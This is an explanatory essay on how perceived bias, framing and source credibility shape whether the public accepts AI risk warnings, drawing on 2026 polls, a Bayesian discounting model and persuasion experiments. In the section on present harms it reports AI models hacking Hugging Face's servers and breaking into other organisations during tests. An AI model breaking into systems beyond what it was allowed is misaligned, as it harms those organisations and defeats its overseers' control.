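# How geopolitical framing and perceived source bias affect whether AI risk warnings are accepted

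## What it means to accept or dismiss a warning about AI

A warning about artificial intelligence (AI) is a public statement that current or future AI systems could do serious harm, such as job losses, attacks on computer networks, machines escaping human control, or human extinction. Scientists, company heads, campaigners and officials all issue such warnings. Their audiences can rarely check the technical claims, so they also judge who is speaking, what the speaker might want, and how the speaker presents the danger. Psychologists and political scientists have studied these judgments for decades on subjects such as climate change and arms control, and researchers have more recently run experiments on messages about AI.

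Suppose the chief executive of an AI company says that systems now in development could escape human control within a few years, and that governments should slow the work down. A university computer scientist with no financial stake in the industry gives the same warning, word for word. How should a listener's responses to the two differ?

If listeners can check the evidence of a danger, such as a test result that outside laboratories can repeat, they should give it the same weight whoever announces it. But most listeners have only the speaker's word. The executive is better informed than the scientist in one respect, having seen systems that the company has not released, but listeners also have more reason to doubt the executive, whose business the statement may help or hurt. The request for a slowdown should be judged separately, because a listener can fully believe the executive about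 the danger and still suspect that the proposed rules would suit the executive's company.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the best-known early warning, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signers included academic scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence named no policy, so readers could agree with it without backing any particular law. By 2026 the companies' warnings had become more specific. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that in April Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, to a vetted group of defenders. In September an Anthropic researcher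 resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the top US companies to slow development together, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

### Belief, concern and support for a remedy

Accepting a warning can mean believing the risk is real, caring about it, or backing action on it. People often do one without the others, as polls from 2026 show.

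The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI as a top issue. That leaves only about 2% who gave both answers, so roughly nine in ten of the people who expect extinction do not treat AI as a leading issue. About 4% named AI as a top issue without thinking extinction likely, and they may have been worried about jobs or another more immediate problem.

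The "don't care" in Jain's title claims more than the numbers support. A top-two question makes AI compete with prices, health care and every other political issue, so a person can be quite worried about AI and still leave it out. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from late September, asked about AI on its own. It found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"), while 25% were not. AI places much lower when it is ranked against other issues. In the June 2026 table from Gallup (2026) of the problems that Americans name, advances in computers and technology never drew more than 1%. Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find* puts AI 29th among 39 issues, although it had climbed more in a year than any other. Polls can therefore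 be cited to support either the claim that the public is alarmed or the claim that it is indifferent.

Measured belief depends just as much on how the question is asked. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) summarises, offered a scale instead of a yes or no. In that poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity by AI "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together, the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk are more than double The Argument's 27%. Some of the gap may reflect events in the three months between the polls, but most of it probably comes from the word "moderate", since a person can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely.

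Supporting a remedy goes further than accepting a warning, and support depends heavily on the remedy. In the Politico poll, 63% saw the danger but only 48% wanted to pause development, while 31% wanted to carry on. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed progress, but only 30% wanted the companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety; 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that most would slow development without stopping it.

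Support for a policy also depends on the alternative offered. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute gave 1,007 likely voters pairs of policies to choose between. A temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's won 63% to 17% against no regulation, but lost 21% to 66% against mandatory safety standards. Respondents could give both answers without changing their estimate of the danger, so low support for a ban is poor evidence that people have dismissed the warning behind it. Survey questions can also blur the difference between believing a warning and supporting action on it. In the same survey, 84% agreed with a statement that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it, but respondents could not indicate that they agreed with only the first part.

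As for the trend, broad opinion soured during 2025 and has moved little since. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. In September the figure was 53%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two waves of a survey of about 1,300 adults, 1,241 of whom took part in both:

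| Answer | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 | Change in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Too little government regulation of AI so far | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Against having a new data center built nearby | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

Only the last change is large enough to stand out from chance. A nearby data center is one of the most concrete forms AI takes, so this result fits Jain's explanation that so few voters rank AI highly because the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives.

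The September warnings do not seem to have shifted these general attitudes much either. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held that view. In the last week of September, after the call for a slowdown, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64%. The comparison is rough, because 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while the later poll reported almost no one as unsure. Neither question mentions extinction, so both polls could have missed a change in that particular belief.

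### Words for the message and the speaker

**Framing** means stressing some aspects of an issue over others, which can change how an audience judges it. For example, one speaker can present Claude Mythos, a model that breaks into software, as a tool that is dangerous in the wrong hands, while another can use the same facts to present it as a system that might one day act on its own. The audience is readier to accept the first framing. When Quinnipiac University asked Americans which worried them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents.

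**Geopolitical framing** presents AI risk in terms of a nation's security or its rivalry with other nations. It presents Mythos as an American lead that China may close, or a weapon that China may steal. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll question that set careful development against rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 voters chose careful development. Measuring how much the mention of China affected their answers would require asking a second group the same question without it. The mention may have an effect, since many people seem undecided about how AI will affect competition with China. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about this, 30% were not sure, the highest share for any of thirteen subjects. Some of that doubt may come from the wording, which did not make clear what a "positive" effect on competition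 would be.

**Source credibility** is how expert and how trustworthy an audience thinks a speaker is. The two need separating because people can accept a speaker's expertise without trusting them. Few people doubt that the heads of AI companies know the technology, yet 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they had little or no trust in them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, asked 2,000 adults who should decide how advanced AI develops. International scientific bodies, government regulators and independent scientific organisations all came ahead of AI companies.

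**Perceived bias** is the belief that a speaker's interests or loyalties slant what they say, even if they are sincere. It is a weaker charge than lying. In a poll by CBS News (2026), 78% said that AI companies encourage the use of AI to give themselves more power, and 71% said that they do it to advance science and medicine, so at least about half the sample gave both answers. Views of the warnings were also mixed. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

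**Rapport** is a listener's sense that the speaker understands them, shares something with them and wishes them well. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota who could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock. If he told other drivers about it at a truck stop, he would start with a rapport that the executive and the computer scientist lack, whatever their credentials.

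### How a survey experiment works

Polls record what people think at one moment, but they don't show whether the speaker or the wording of a message made them think it. To test that, researchers use a **survey experiment**, in which they randomly assign respondents to see different versions of a message and compare their answers.

For the warning by the executive and the scientist, a researcher might recruit 1,000 adults and have a computer randomly assign 500 to each of two groups. Everyone reads the same words, but one group sees the executive's name above them and the other sees the scientist's. Each person then answers yes or no when asked whether the risk is serious. Suppose 260 people (52%) in the executive's group and 300 (60%) in the scientist's group say yes. With yes scored as 1 and no as 0, these shares are the groups' average scores, and the estimated effect of the speaker is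 the difference in means, 60 − 52 = 8 percentage points.

Random assignment lets the researcher attribute those 8 points to the speaker. In ordinary life, people who listen to scientists differ from people who listen to executives in education, politics and prior worry about AI, and any of these differences could produce a gap. Random assignment spreads them evenly between the groups, apart from chance.

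The margin of error is an allowance for that luck. At the usual 95% level, the margin for a difference between two shares is

1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 500 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 500) ≈ 0.061,

or 6.1 points. The true effect plausibly lies between about 2 and 14 points, a range that excludes zero, so the speaker probably made some difference. With 200 people in each group the margin would grow to 9.7 points, and the same 8-point gap would be compatible with no effect at all. The margin for a difference is also wider than the margin for either group alone, about 4.4 points here. Readers who compare a gap with the single margin that a poll prints will see effects that are not there.

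Published margins of error also call for some caution. The CBS News and Politico polls each had 2,064 respondents, yet CBS gives a margin of 2.7 points and Politico gives 2.2. The CBS formula accounts for the precision lost through weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population. Politico's figure matches the textbook formula for that sample size, which doesn't adjust for weighting. Neither margin accounts for the possibility that people who join survey panels differ from those who don't.

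A simpler design is to ask one audience the same questions twice. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026, and sensibly measured perceived risk, confidence and priority separately. But without a comparison group, a before-and-after survey can't show whether any change in answers came from the argument, from answering the same questions twice, or from wanting to please the hosts. The audience also chose to attend a talk on extinction, so it isn't representative of the public.

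Even a well-run survey experiment usually measures opinion minutes after people read the message, with no one arguing against it. Finding out whether the effect lasts requires interviewing the same people again weeks later, and individual opinions change a good deal in that time. Between the two Annenberg Public Policy Center survey waves, the correlation between a person's earlier and later answers on AI's impact was 0.64 (1 would mean perfect consistency), even though the national totals hardly moved. An effect of a few points could easily disappear amid changes of that size.

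Behaviour is even harder to predict from a survey, because respondents can say they support a slowdown without having to do anything about it. Survey answers can also understate what people will do. Jain recalls that before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States, polls showed that ending it was unpopular but gave little sign of how badly Republicans would suffer for it in the 2022 elections.

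## How listeners discount a speaker they think is biased

A listener who cannot check a warning about AI can still ask why the speaker gave it. The speaker may have noticed a real danger, but may also want to sell a product, belong to a political camp, or be addressing an audience that likes such warnings. The better these other motives explain the warning, the weaker it is as evidence of danger.

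The psychologist Harold Kelley's discounting principle holds that listeners give the facts less credit as the cause of a statement when the speaker also had a motive to make it. He also described the reverse, the augmentation principle, in which listeners give the facts more credit because the speaker had a motive or was under pressure to say the opposite. Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, applied both principles to persuasion. In Wood's account, listeners use what they know about a speaker to predict the speaker's position, then hear the message and work out why the speaker took the position in it. They use that explanation to judge whether the speaker is biased. This judgment, together with how much of the argument they took in, determines how far their opinion moves.

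### The discounting formula

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, turns this reasoning into a calculation. It needs four numbers:

- p is the chance of danger, as the listener sees it before the warning.
- h is the chance that an honest speaker warns when there is danger.
- f is the chance that an honest speaker warns when there is no danger, which is a false alarm.
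- q is the chance that this particular speaker would warn regardless of the facts.

If the danger is real, the speaker warns with probability q + (1 − q)h: either the motive produces the warning, or it doesn't and the speaker responds to the evidence. If there is no danger, the probability is q + (1 − q)f. The listener's belief after the warning should then be

p[q + (1 − q)h] / ( p[q + (1 − q)h] + (1 − p)[q + (1 − q)f] ).

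If p = 0.1, h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the danger is real on 100 of every 1,000 occasions when someone might raise an alarm. A speaker with no ulterior motive (q = 0) warns on 90 of those 100 and mistakenly on 90 of the other 900. Half of the warnings are correct, so a warning raises the listener's belief from 10% to 50%. If there is an even chance that the speaker would warn regardless (q = 0.5), they warn on 95 of the dangerous occasions and 495 of the harmless ones, so a warning raises belief to only 16% (95 out of 590). If the speaker always warns (q = 1), belief stays at 10%.

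| Chance the speaker would warn regardless (q) | How many times likelier a warning is if the danger is real | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 35% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 16% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 10% |

The first doubts about a speaker weaken a warning the most. If listeners suspect a one-in-ten chance that the speaker would warn regardless of the evidence, the warning loses 15 of the 40 points that an honest speaker would have gained. An honest speaker rarely raises a false alarm, so even a small chance of an automatic warning nearly doubles the false-alarm rate. Critics can therefore weaken a warning by making a motive seem possible, without proving that the speaker has one.

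If a speaker who would gain from warning says nothing, the motive evidently did not determine their choice, so q drops out of the calculation. With the same numbers, the listener's belief in the danger falls to about 1%, however strongly they suspected bias beforehand.

A listener can also stay unconvinced without suspecting the speaker of bias. For someone who starts at p = 0.01, a warning from a wholly honest speaker raises belief only to about 8%. Wood made the related point that when a claim is very far from listeners' own view, they may be unwilling to accept that the facts are the reason for it, whoever makes it. Doubt about a warning of human extinction is therefore, on its own, poor evidence that the listener distrusts the speaker.

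These numbers are all illustrative. We can estimate h and f for weather forecasters from their long record of hits and false alarms, but nobody has such a record for warnings of human extinction. So two reasonable people can agree about a speaker's motives and still disagree about how reliable even an honest expert would be about extinction.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

A **costly signal** is an act that supports a claim because it requires a sacrifice that an insincere speaker would be unlikely to make. For example, someone who resigns from an AI company to speak gives up a salary. Such a sacrifice lowers q, since a person who would warn only for gain no longer gains. It may also lower f, since a person with something to lose has reason to check the evidence first.

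Suppose the cost removes any ulterior motive (q = 0) and cuts the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2%. On the 1,000 imagined occasions, the speaker still gives 90 correct warnings but only 18 mistaken ones, so the listener's belief in a warning rises to 83%.

That calculation assumes that the penalty for speaking deters only bad warnings, but it will probably also silence some people who have seen a real danger and can't accept the penalty. If it halves h to 0.45, belief after a warning is still high, at 71%. Silence becomes less reassuring, because it leaves belief at about 6%, compared with 1% when speaking carried no penalty.

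A reason to keep quiet does not by itself make a speaker's warning more credible. If the motive for silence operates regardless of the facts, it suppresses true and false warnings in the same proportion, so the warnings that do come out deserve the same 50% as an honest speaker's. The further rise to 83% depends on the speaker having been more careful. Giving the warning must also require a sacrifice that an insincere person would refuse to make. A speaker who loses a job by warning but gains a large following and a book contract may have sacrificed nothing on balance.

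Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* recounts an experiment in which a criminal argued for stronger law enforcement, against his own interest (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966). He was much more persuasive than when he argued for weaker enforcement, and about as persuasive as a prosecutor. His general reputation was the same in both versions, but self-interest could explain only his argument for weaker enforcement.

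Wood lists this experiment among nine studies with broadly the same result. Audiences generally rated speakers who took an unexpected position as more honest, sincere, expert and impartial, and changed their minds more. One exception is Koeske and Crano (1968), which Wood also cites. It compared a speaker who took the expected position with one the audience knew nothing about, and the predictable speaker lost a little credibility but persuaded just as well. Most experiments lack this baseline and compare a suspected speaker only with an admired or surprising one. A gap between those two could come from a penalty for the suspected speaker, a bonus for the other, or both.

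### Speakers who share a motive

A long list of signatures can be strong evidence. Suppose five honest speakers reach their conclusions independently, and each has a 90% chance of warning if the risk is real (h = 0.9) and a 10% chance if it isn't (f = 0.1). If all five warn, a listener's belief that the risk is real rises from 10% to more than 99.9%. Even if each speaker has a 50% chance of having a motive to warn regardless of the evidence (q = 0.5), five warnings raise belief to 63%, as long as those motives are unrelated.

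The result is very different if the five speakers share a single motive that drives either all of them or none. There is then a 50% chance that all five warn because of the motive, whether or not the danger is real. The probability of five warnings is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.795 if the danger is real, and almost exactly 0.5 if it isn't. The listener should then put the probability of danger at 15%, slightly below the 16% that a single such speaker would produce. It is lower because honest people sometimes miss a real danger, so perfect agreement is slight evidence that the motive is driving the warnings. Adding more speakers with the same motive doesn't help. Even if honest speakers never missed a danger, an unlimited number of warnings could not raise the listener's estimate above 18%.

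Adding one speaker from outside the group raises belief far more than adding another from inside it. If one speaker suspected of bias gives a warning and a disinterested expert independently agrees, belief rises to 63%, the same as with five speakers whose motives are unrelated. This is why it mattered that academic scientists as well as company heads signed the one-sentence statement of 2023. But the scientists' signatures add less the more they rely on the companies for information or share other pressures, such as research funding or a circle of colleagues who all expect the worst.

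### Oppenheimer and Pravda

The calculation describes how listeners should respond, and experiments can show whether they do. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, ran the classic test on students in a Yale history course. Each student read four short articles on current controversies, each with a source named at the end. One article discussed whether a practical atomic-powered submarine could be built at the time. Some students saw it credited to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Others saw the same text credited to Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a questionnaire five days earlier, 94% of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, while 1% had rated Pravda trustworthy.

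Hovland and Weiss counted the readers who moved towards an article's conclusion and subtracted those who moved away. On submarines, the net change was 36% when the article was attributed to Oppenheimer and zero when it was attributed to Pravda. Across all four topics, it was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The students learned the facts about equally well from both, answering 84.0% and 81.5% of the quiz questions correctly, so they understood the articles from distrusted sources but were less likely to accept their conclusions.

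The effect varied by topic. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist changed the opinions of slightly more readers than *Fortune* magazine did (16.7% and 12.9%). The 36-point gap on submarines is a rough figure because the main analysis included only 61 students, 25 of whom read the Oppenheimer version and 36 the Pravda version.

The cause of the gap is also unclear. Oppenheimer differed from Pravda in expertise and nationality as well as in trustworthiness. The Soviet Union was also America's main adversary in 1951, so some students may have discounted Pravda's claim because it came from a rival (a related habit, discounting a rival's proposals, is called reactive devaluation). Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess object more generally, in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, that nearly all research takes a source's credibility as given, which can badly confound its effects with those of other factors.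 Hovland and Weiss themselves pointed out that they had no neutral source for comparison, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from distrust of Pravda and how much from deference to Oppenheimer.

In a second test four weeks later, net agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points to about 12%, while net agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4 points to about 14%, so the trusted sources no longer had an advantage. On submarines, net agreement with Oppenheimer had fallen from 36% to 20%, and net agreement with Pravda had risen from zero to 14%.

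Psychologists call the late rise in agreement with a distrusted source the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss attributed it to readers forgetting the content at the same rate whoever wrote it, but forgetting their reason for rejecting it faster. After a month, many of them remember the claim and no longer connect it with Pravda. Among students who had at first disagreed with a distrusted source, the share who could name that source fell from 93% to 55%. Later experimenters have found the rise only under certain conditions. For example, the message must be strong enough to persuade readers once their suspicion fades.

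The effect of distrusting a speaker can fade with time, so a poll taken the day after a controversial figure warns about AI may exaggerate how much the speaker matters in the long run. But Hovland and Weiss expected the effect not to fade when thinking of the issue brings the speaker to mind. News coverage of AI risk names the same few executives, which could keep people suspicious of them for years.

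### Sincere speakers with a slanted view

A speaker can be biased in two ways. A speaker with a **reporting bias** is unwilling to say what they really think, perhaps because the audience would dislike it. For example, a politician who talks up the danger of AI to worried parents may have a reporting bias. A speaker with a **knowledge bias** says what they think, but their background or sources of information have given them a skewed picture. An engineer who has spent ten years among colleagues who all expect a catastrophe may have this kind of bias.

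Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) tested both in one experiment, which Wood's thesis describes. Their subjects read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting the river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change slowly and risk ruining the river for good. The subjects, who started out neutral, then read part of a pro-environment campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor.

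The experimenters kept the speech's position fixed and varied what subjects knew about the lawyer giving it and his audience. Some subjects learned that he had previously worked with environmental interests and others that he had worked with industry, which shaped what they expected him to believe. Some learned that he was speaking to environmentalists and people who lived off tourism, and others to the company's workers, which shaped what they expected him to find convenient to say.

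Subjects were less persuaded when they could predict the lawyer's position from his past or from his audience's wishes. In the first case, they judged him sincere but discounted what he said because they thought his view of the problem was skewed. In the second, they judged him insincere. He was more persuasive when he defied expectations, for instance by telling the company's workers that the company must clean up.

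Either kind of bias raises q, because either can produce a warning when there is no danger, but they call for different remedies. A personal sacrifice is good evidence against a reporting bias but poor evidence against a knowledge bias, since a sincere person with a mistaken view would also willingly make the sacrifice. An engineer who resigns over a danger shows that they believe in it, but not that they are right, so listeners are wrong to treat the resignation as proof of the danger. Similarly, the Politico respondents who thought AI leaders were sincere about extinction could still have given their warnings little weight.

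Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) argued that psychologists had mostly overlooked bias or lumped it together with untrustworthiness. According to an abstract reproduced by ExpertFile, a directory of researchers, they compared the two by looking at speakers who switch positions. People expect biased speakers to be more consistent in their positions than objective ones, so a biased speaker's change of mind is more surprising. By Kelley's augmentation principle, it should also be more persuasive, because the old bias can't explain the new position. People don't expect the same consistency from dishonest speakers, who may say whatever suits them at the time. If this carries over to AI, an executive who dismissed the danger for years and then began to warn of it would be more convincing than one who had warned of it all along, provided that listeners could find no new motive for the switch.

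### Telling people that a chatbot is biased

In most of these experiments, the speaker already had a reputation or background. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) randomly assigned which participants were led to suspect bias and measured how this changed the persuasiveness of the same speaker. Their sample of 2,144 American adults was also far larger.

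Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. They then discussed it with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for three rounds. The experimenters had instructed the chatbot to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up. Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

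- a blank waiting screen
- a general caution that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to correct this
- a statement that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party the participant opposed
- the same statement, along with facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party

Participants who saw the blank screen moved 1.20 points towards the economists' view on a five-point scale. Those who saw the strongest message moved 0.86 points, which is 28% less (95% interval 16% to 40%). The version without Altman reduced the shift by 23%. The share who reversed their opinion completely fell from 34.4% with the blank screen to 22.1% with the strongest message.

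The general caution had no detectable effect, which is a little unexpected because a Macmillan psychology textbook reports that people are harder to persuade when warned that a persuasion attempt is coming. The discounting formula suggests a reason. Knowing that a speaker may be biased in some unspecified direction hardly changes q, because it doesn't explain why the speaker argued for this particular conclusion, whereas knowing that the speaker sides with the other party seems to explain it at once.

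DiGiuseppe and Robison also examined the transcripts. Participants who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued back more, whereas people who were simply giving the chatbot less weight might have been expected to write less and let its arguments pass. DiGiuseppe and Robison take this as a sign that participants were defending their political side. That may be right, but a careful listener who has just learned that a speaker is biased should also examine the arguments more closely, and this would produce similar transcripts. The effect was no larger among strong partisans or among those who most disliked the other party, which is some evidence against a purely tribal explanation.

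This experiment is only indirect evidence about people who warn of AI risk, because its source was an AI and its subject was economic policy. People may hold a person's politics against them more than a program's. Each participant also had just one short conversation and answered immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect would fade as it did at Yale. The experiment still gives a rough idea of the effect's size, since an explicit accusation of partisan bias moments before the argument reduced the argument's effect by about a quarter.

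### When discounting is sound and when it is an error

A speaker's motive is relevant to how much to trust their testimony, but not to evidence that other people can check. Suppose a company announces that its AI model has found a serious flaw in a widely used program. Once the program's maintainers have examined the code and confirmed the flaw, it is a mistake to dismiss the claim because the company had a motive to make it.

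A speaker's motives still affect which evidence they show. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 tests on a harmless system, and each has a 5% chance of giving an alarming result by accident. The chance of at least one alarming result is 64%. A laboratory that wanted to frighten people could publish that result and withhold the rest. Someone who repeated the published test on the same system with the same inputs might well get the same result, so a proper check includes asking what other tests the laboratory ran.

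Many warnings about AI combine checkable evidence with the speaker's own judgment. A claim that a present system broke out of a test environment may come with logs that outsiders can inspect. A claim that a future system will escape human control depends much more on the speaker's judgment, so it is legitimate for listeners to discount it if they think the speaker is biased. It would be equally wrong to distrust the logs because the forecast is suspect or to trust the forecast because the logs are good.

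Taking bias as evidence against a claim is another error. When q = 1, the warning is entirely predictable and therefore uninformative, so belief returns to its starting point of 10% and goes no lower. Students who read the affirmative version of the submarine article under Pravda's name had good reason to give Pravda's word no weight, but counting it against the claim would have misled them. The claim was correct, and the United States launched a nuclear-powered submarine in 1954.

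Listeners are also poor judges of q. *The Bias Blind Spot*, by Pronin, Lin and Ross, reports three studies in which people saw biases much more readily in others than in themselves. Surveyed students and airport travellers rated themselves less biased than their classmates, their fellow travellers or the average American. In five experiments by Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), people judged the value of used cars from estimates by friends of the buyer or the seller. Participants who identified with the seller gave more weight to the high estimate. Birnbaum and Stegner argued that the loose notion of credibility combines the source's expertise, the source's bias and the point of view of the person judging. Someone whose job or investments depend on rapid AI development may likewise notice the interests of a speaker who warns about AI long before they notice their own.

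Dislike may make this worse. People have strong feelings about figures such as Altman and Elon Musk, but *Everyone I Don't Like Is Biased* (2026) notes that psychologists know less about how people attribute bias to familiar figures than to an "average other". The chatbot experiment shows how easily others can steer such judgments. Its messages about Altman used only true statements and genuine photographs, but they told some participants that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden and others that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Each group had a real reason to suspect him of bias but wasn't told about the other donation, which would have given them reason to doubt that suspicion.

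The effect of perceived bias depends on how closely people are listening. Chaiken (1980) found that people who feel involved in an issue respond mainly to the arguments, while those who don't rely more on their impressions of the speaker. Few Americans rank AI among their main political concerns, so most people who hear a warning about it probably feel uninvolved. If they doubt the speaker, they may reject the warning before considering the evidence.

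The formula covers only belief that the danger is real. A proposed remedy needs its own estimate of q, which will often be higher. For example, a listener could reasonably put q at 0.1 for a company head's warning and 0.8 for the rules that the same person proposes. A listener who rejects the warning because the rules look self-serving is mistakenly applying the q of 0.8 to the warning.

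## When AI companies warn about their own products

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that their most advanced models had become dangerous and that independent evaluators should test such models before release. Both companies were then preparing to sell shares to the public. Associated Press reporter Garance Burke asked experts, analysts and former government evaluators what the companies stood to gain (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). They thought the companies wanted public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules while the market is unregulated. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

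Critics say AI companies issue such warnings to advertise their products, to distract from present harms, or to promote rules that would shut out rivals. In the best-known reply, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls all three explanations clearly false. He argues that researchers without company ties are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

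### Danger as advertising

The charge that AI companies' warnings are advertising is most persuasive when it doesn't depend on anyone lying. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that investors have put vast sums into AI and will profit only if people use it in every part of their lives. In his account, people will do that only if they think it is extraordinarily powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation, which would surely seem able to do routine work such as answering a customer's emails. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, had insisted that the fears inside the companies were not a marketing stunt. Serazio answers that a warning can be true and still help to sell the product, whether or not the speaker intends it to.

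This version is hard to refute, but it gives listeners little reason to disbelieve the warning. In the discounting formula, a motive weakens a warning only if the speaker would have issued the same warning without any danger, so the fact that a speaker profits from a warning is not enough to discount it.

AI companies' paid advertising suggests that they don't consider fear a good way to win customers, which is some reason to doubt that they would talk about extinction if they saw no risk of it. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, and some of the advertisements he mentions offer help with book clubs and children's fan letters. Talk of catastrophe might work better on investors. Anthropic's share sale on 19 November raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest ever, according to Hiscott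 and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The warnings evidently didn't scare investors off, but we can't tell from the sale alone whether they attracted any, since buyers also had the company's products and revenue to consider.

Alexander's point about foolishness is somewhat persuasive, because a warning of catastrophe carries risks that ordinary advertising doesn't. Hiscott and Hendrycks also report lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control, and a plaintiff would want to quote a chief executive's statement that such systems might escape control. But Alexander's argument counts only against a deliberate plot, and Serazio's version doesn't require one.

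### Distant risks and present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told Burke that the September debate had pushed aside dangers that exist today, and pointed out that militaries already use AI systems to kill people. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says that Anthropic has, since its first safety policy, worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from existing chatbots. People have used Claude in fraud schemes and, according to cybersecurity researchers, to steal Mexican government data.

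Companies would have good reason to prefer discussing distant risks such as extinction. Nobody can sue over an extinction that has not happened, whereas a fraud victim or a town short of water has a grievance against a specific firm. Lawmakers' time is also limited, so a hearing about superintelligence leaves less time for AI's use in military targeting.

The charge does not fit the September warnings well, however, because recent incidents had prompted much of the alarm. In July, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. Burke lists uncontrolled hacking among the subjects neglected when people talk about extinction. Yet news stories about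 the warnings repeatedly cited those hacks, which are both a present harm and the best available evidence for the future one.

Ordinary worries, such as job loss, have not faded either. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. That comparison can't show what people would have worried about if nobody had mentioned extinction, and it doesn't cover lawmakers or newspaper editors. Shoker's military example is harder to answer than the others, since a debate about runaway machines could easily leave out weapons that work as intended. Still, the danger a company warns about may be real even if it is the wrong one to focus on.

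### Rules that shut out rivals

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded to a blog post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. 404 Media quotes his reply: "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". **Regulatory capture** means that rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Sacks held Anthropic mainly responsible for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. In a January 2026 interview on the No Priors podcast, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, similarly said that company heads who ask governments for more regulation have a deep conflict of interest and are speaking up for their own firms.

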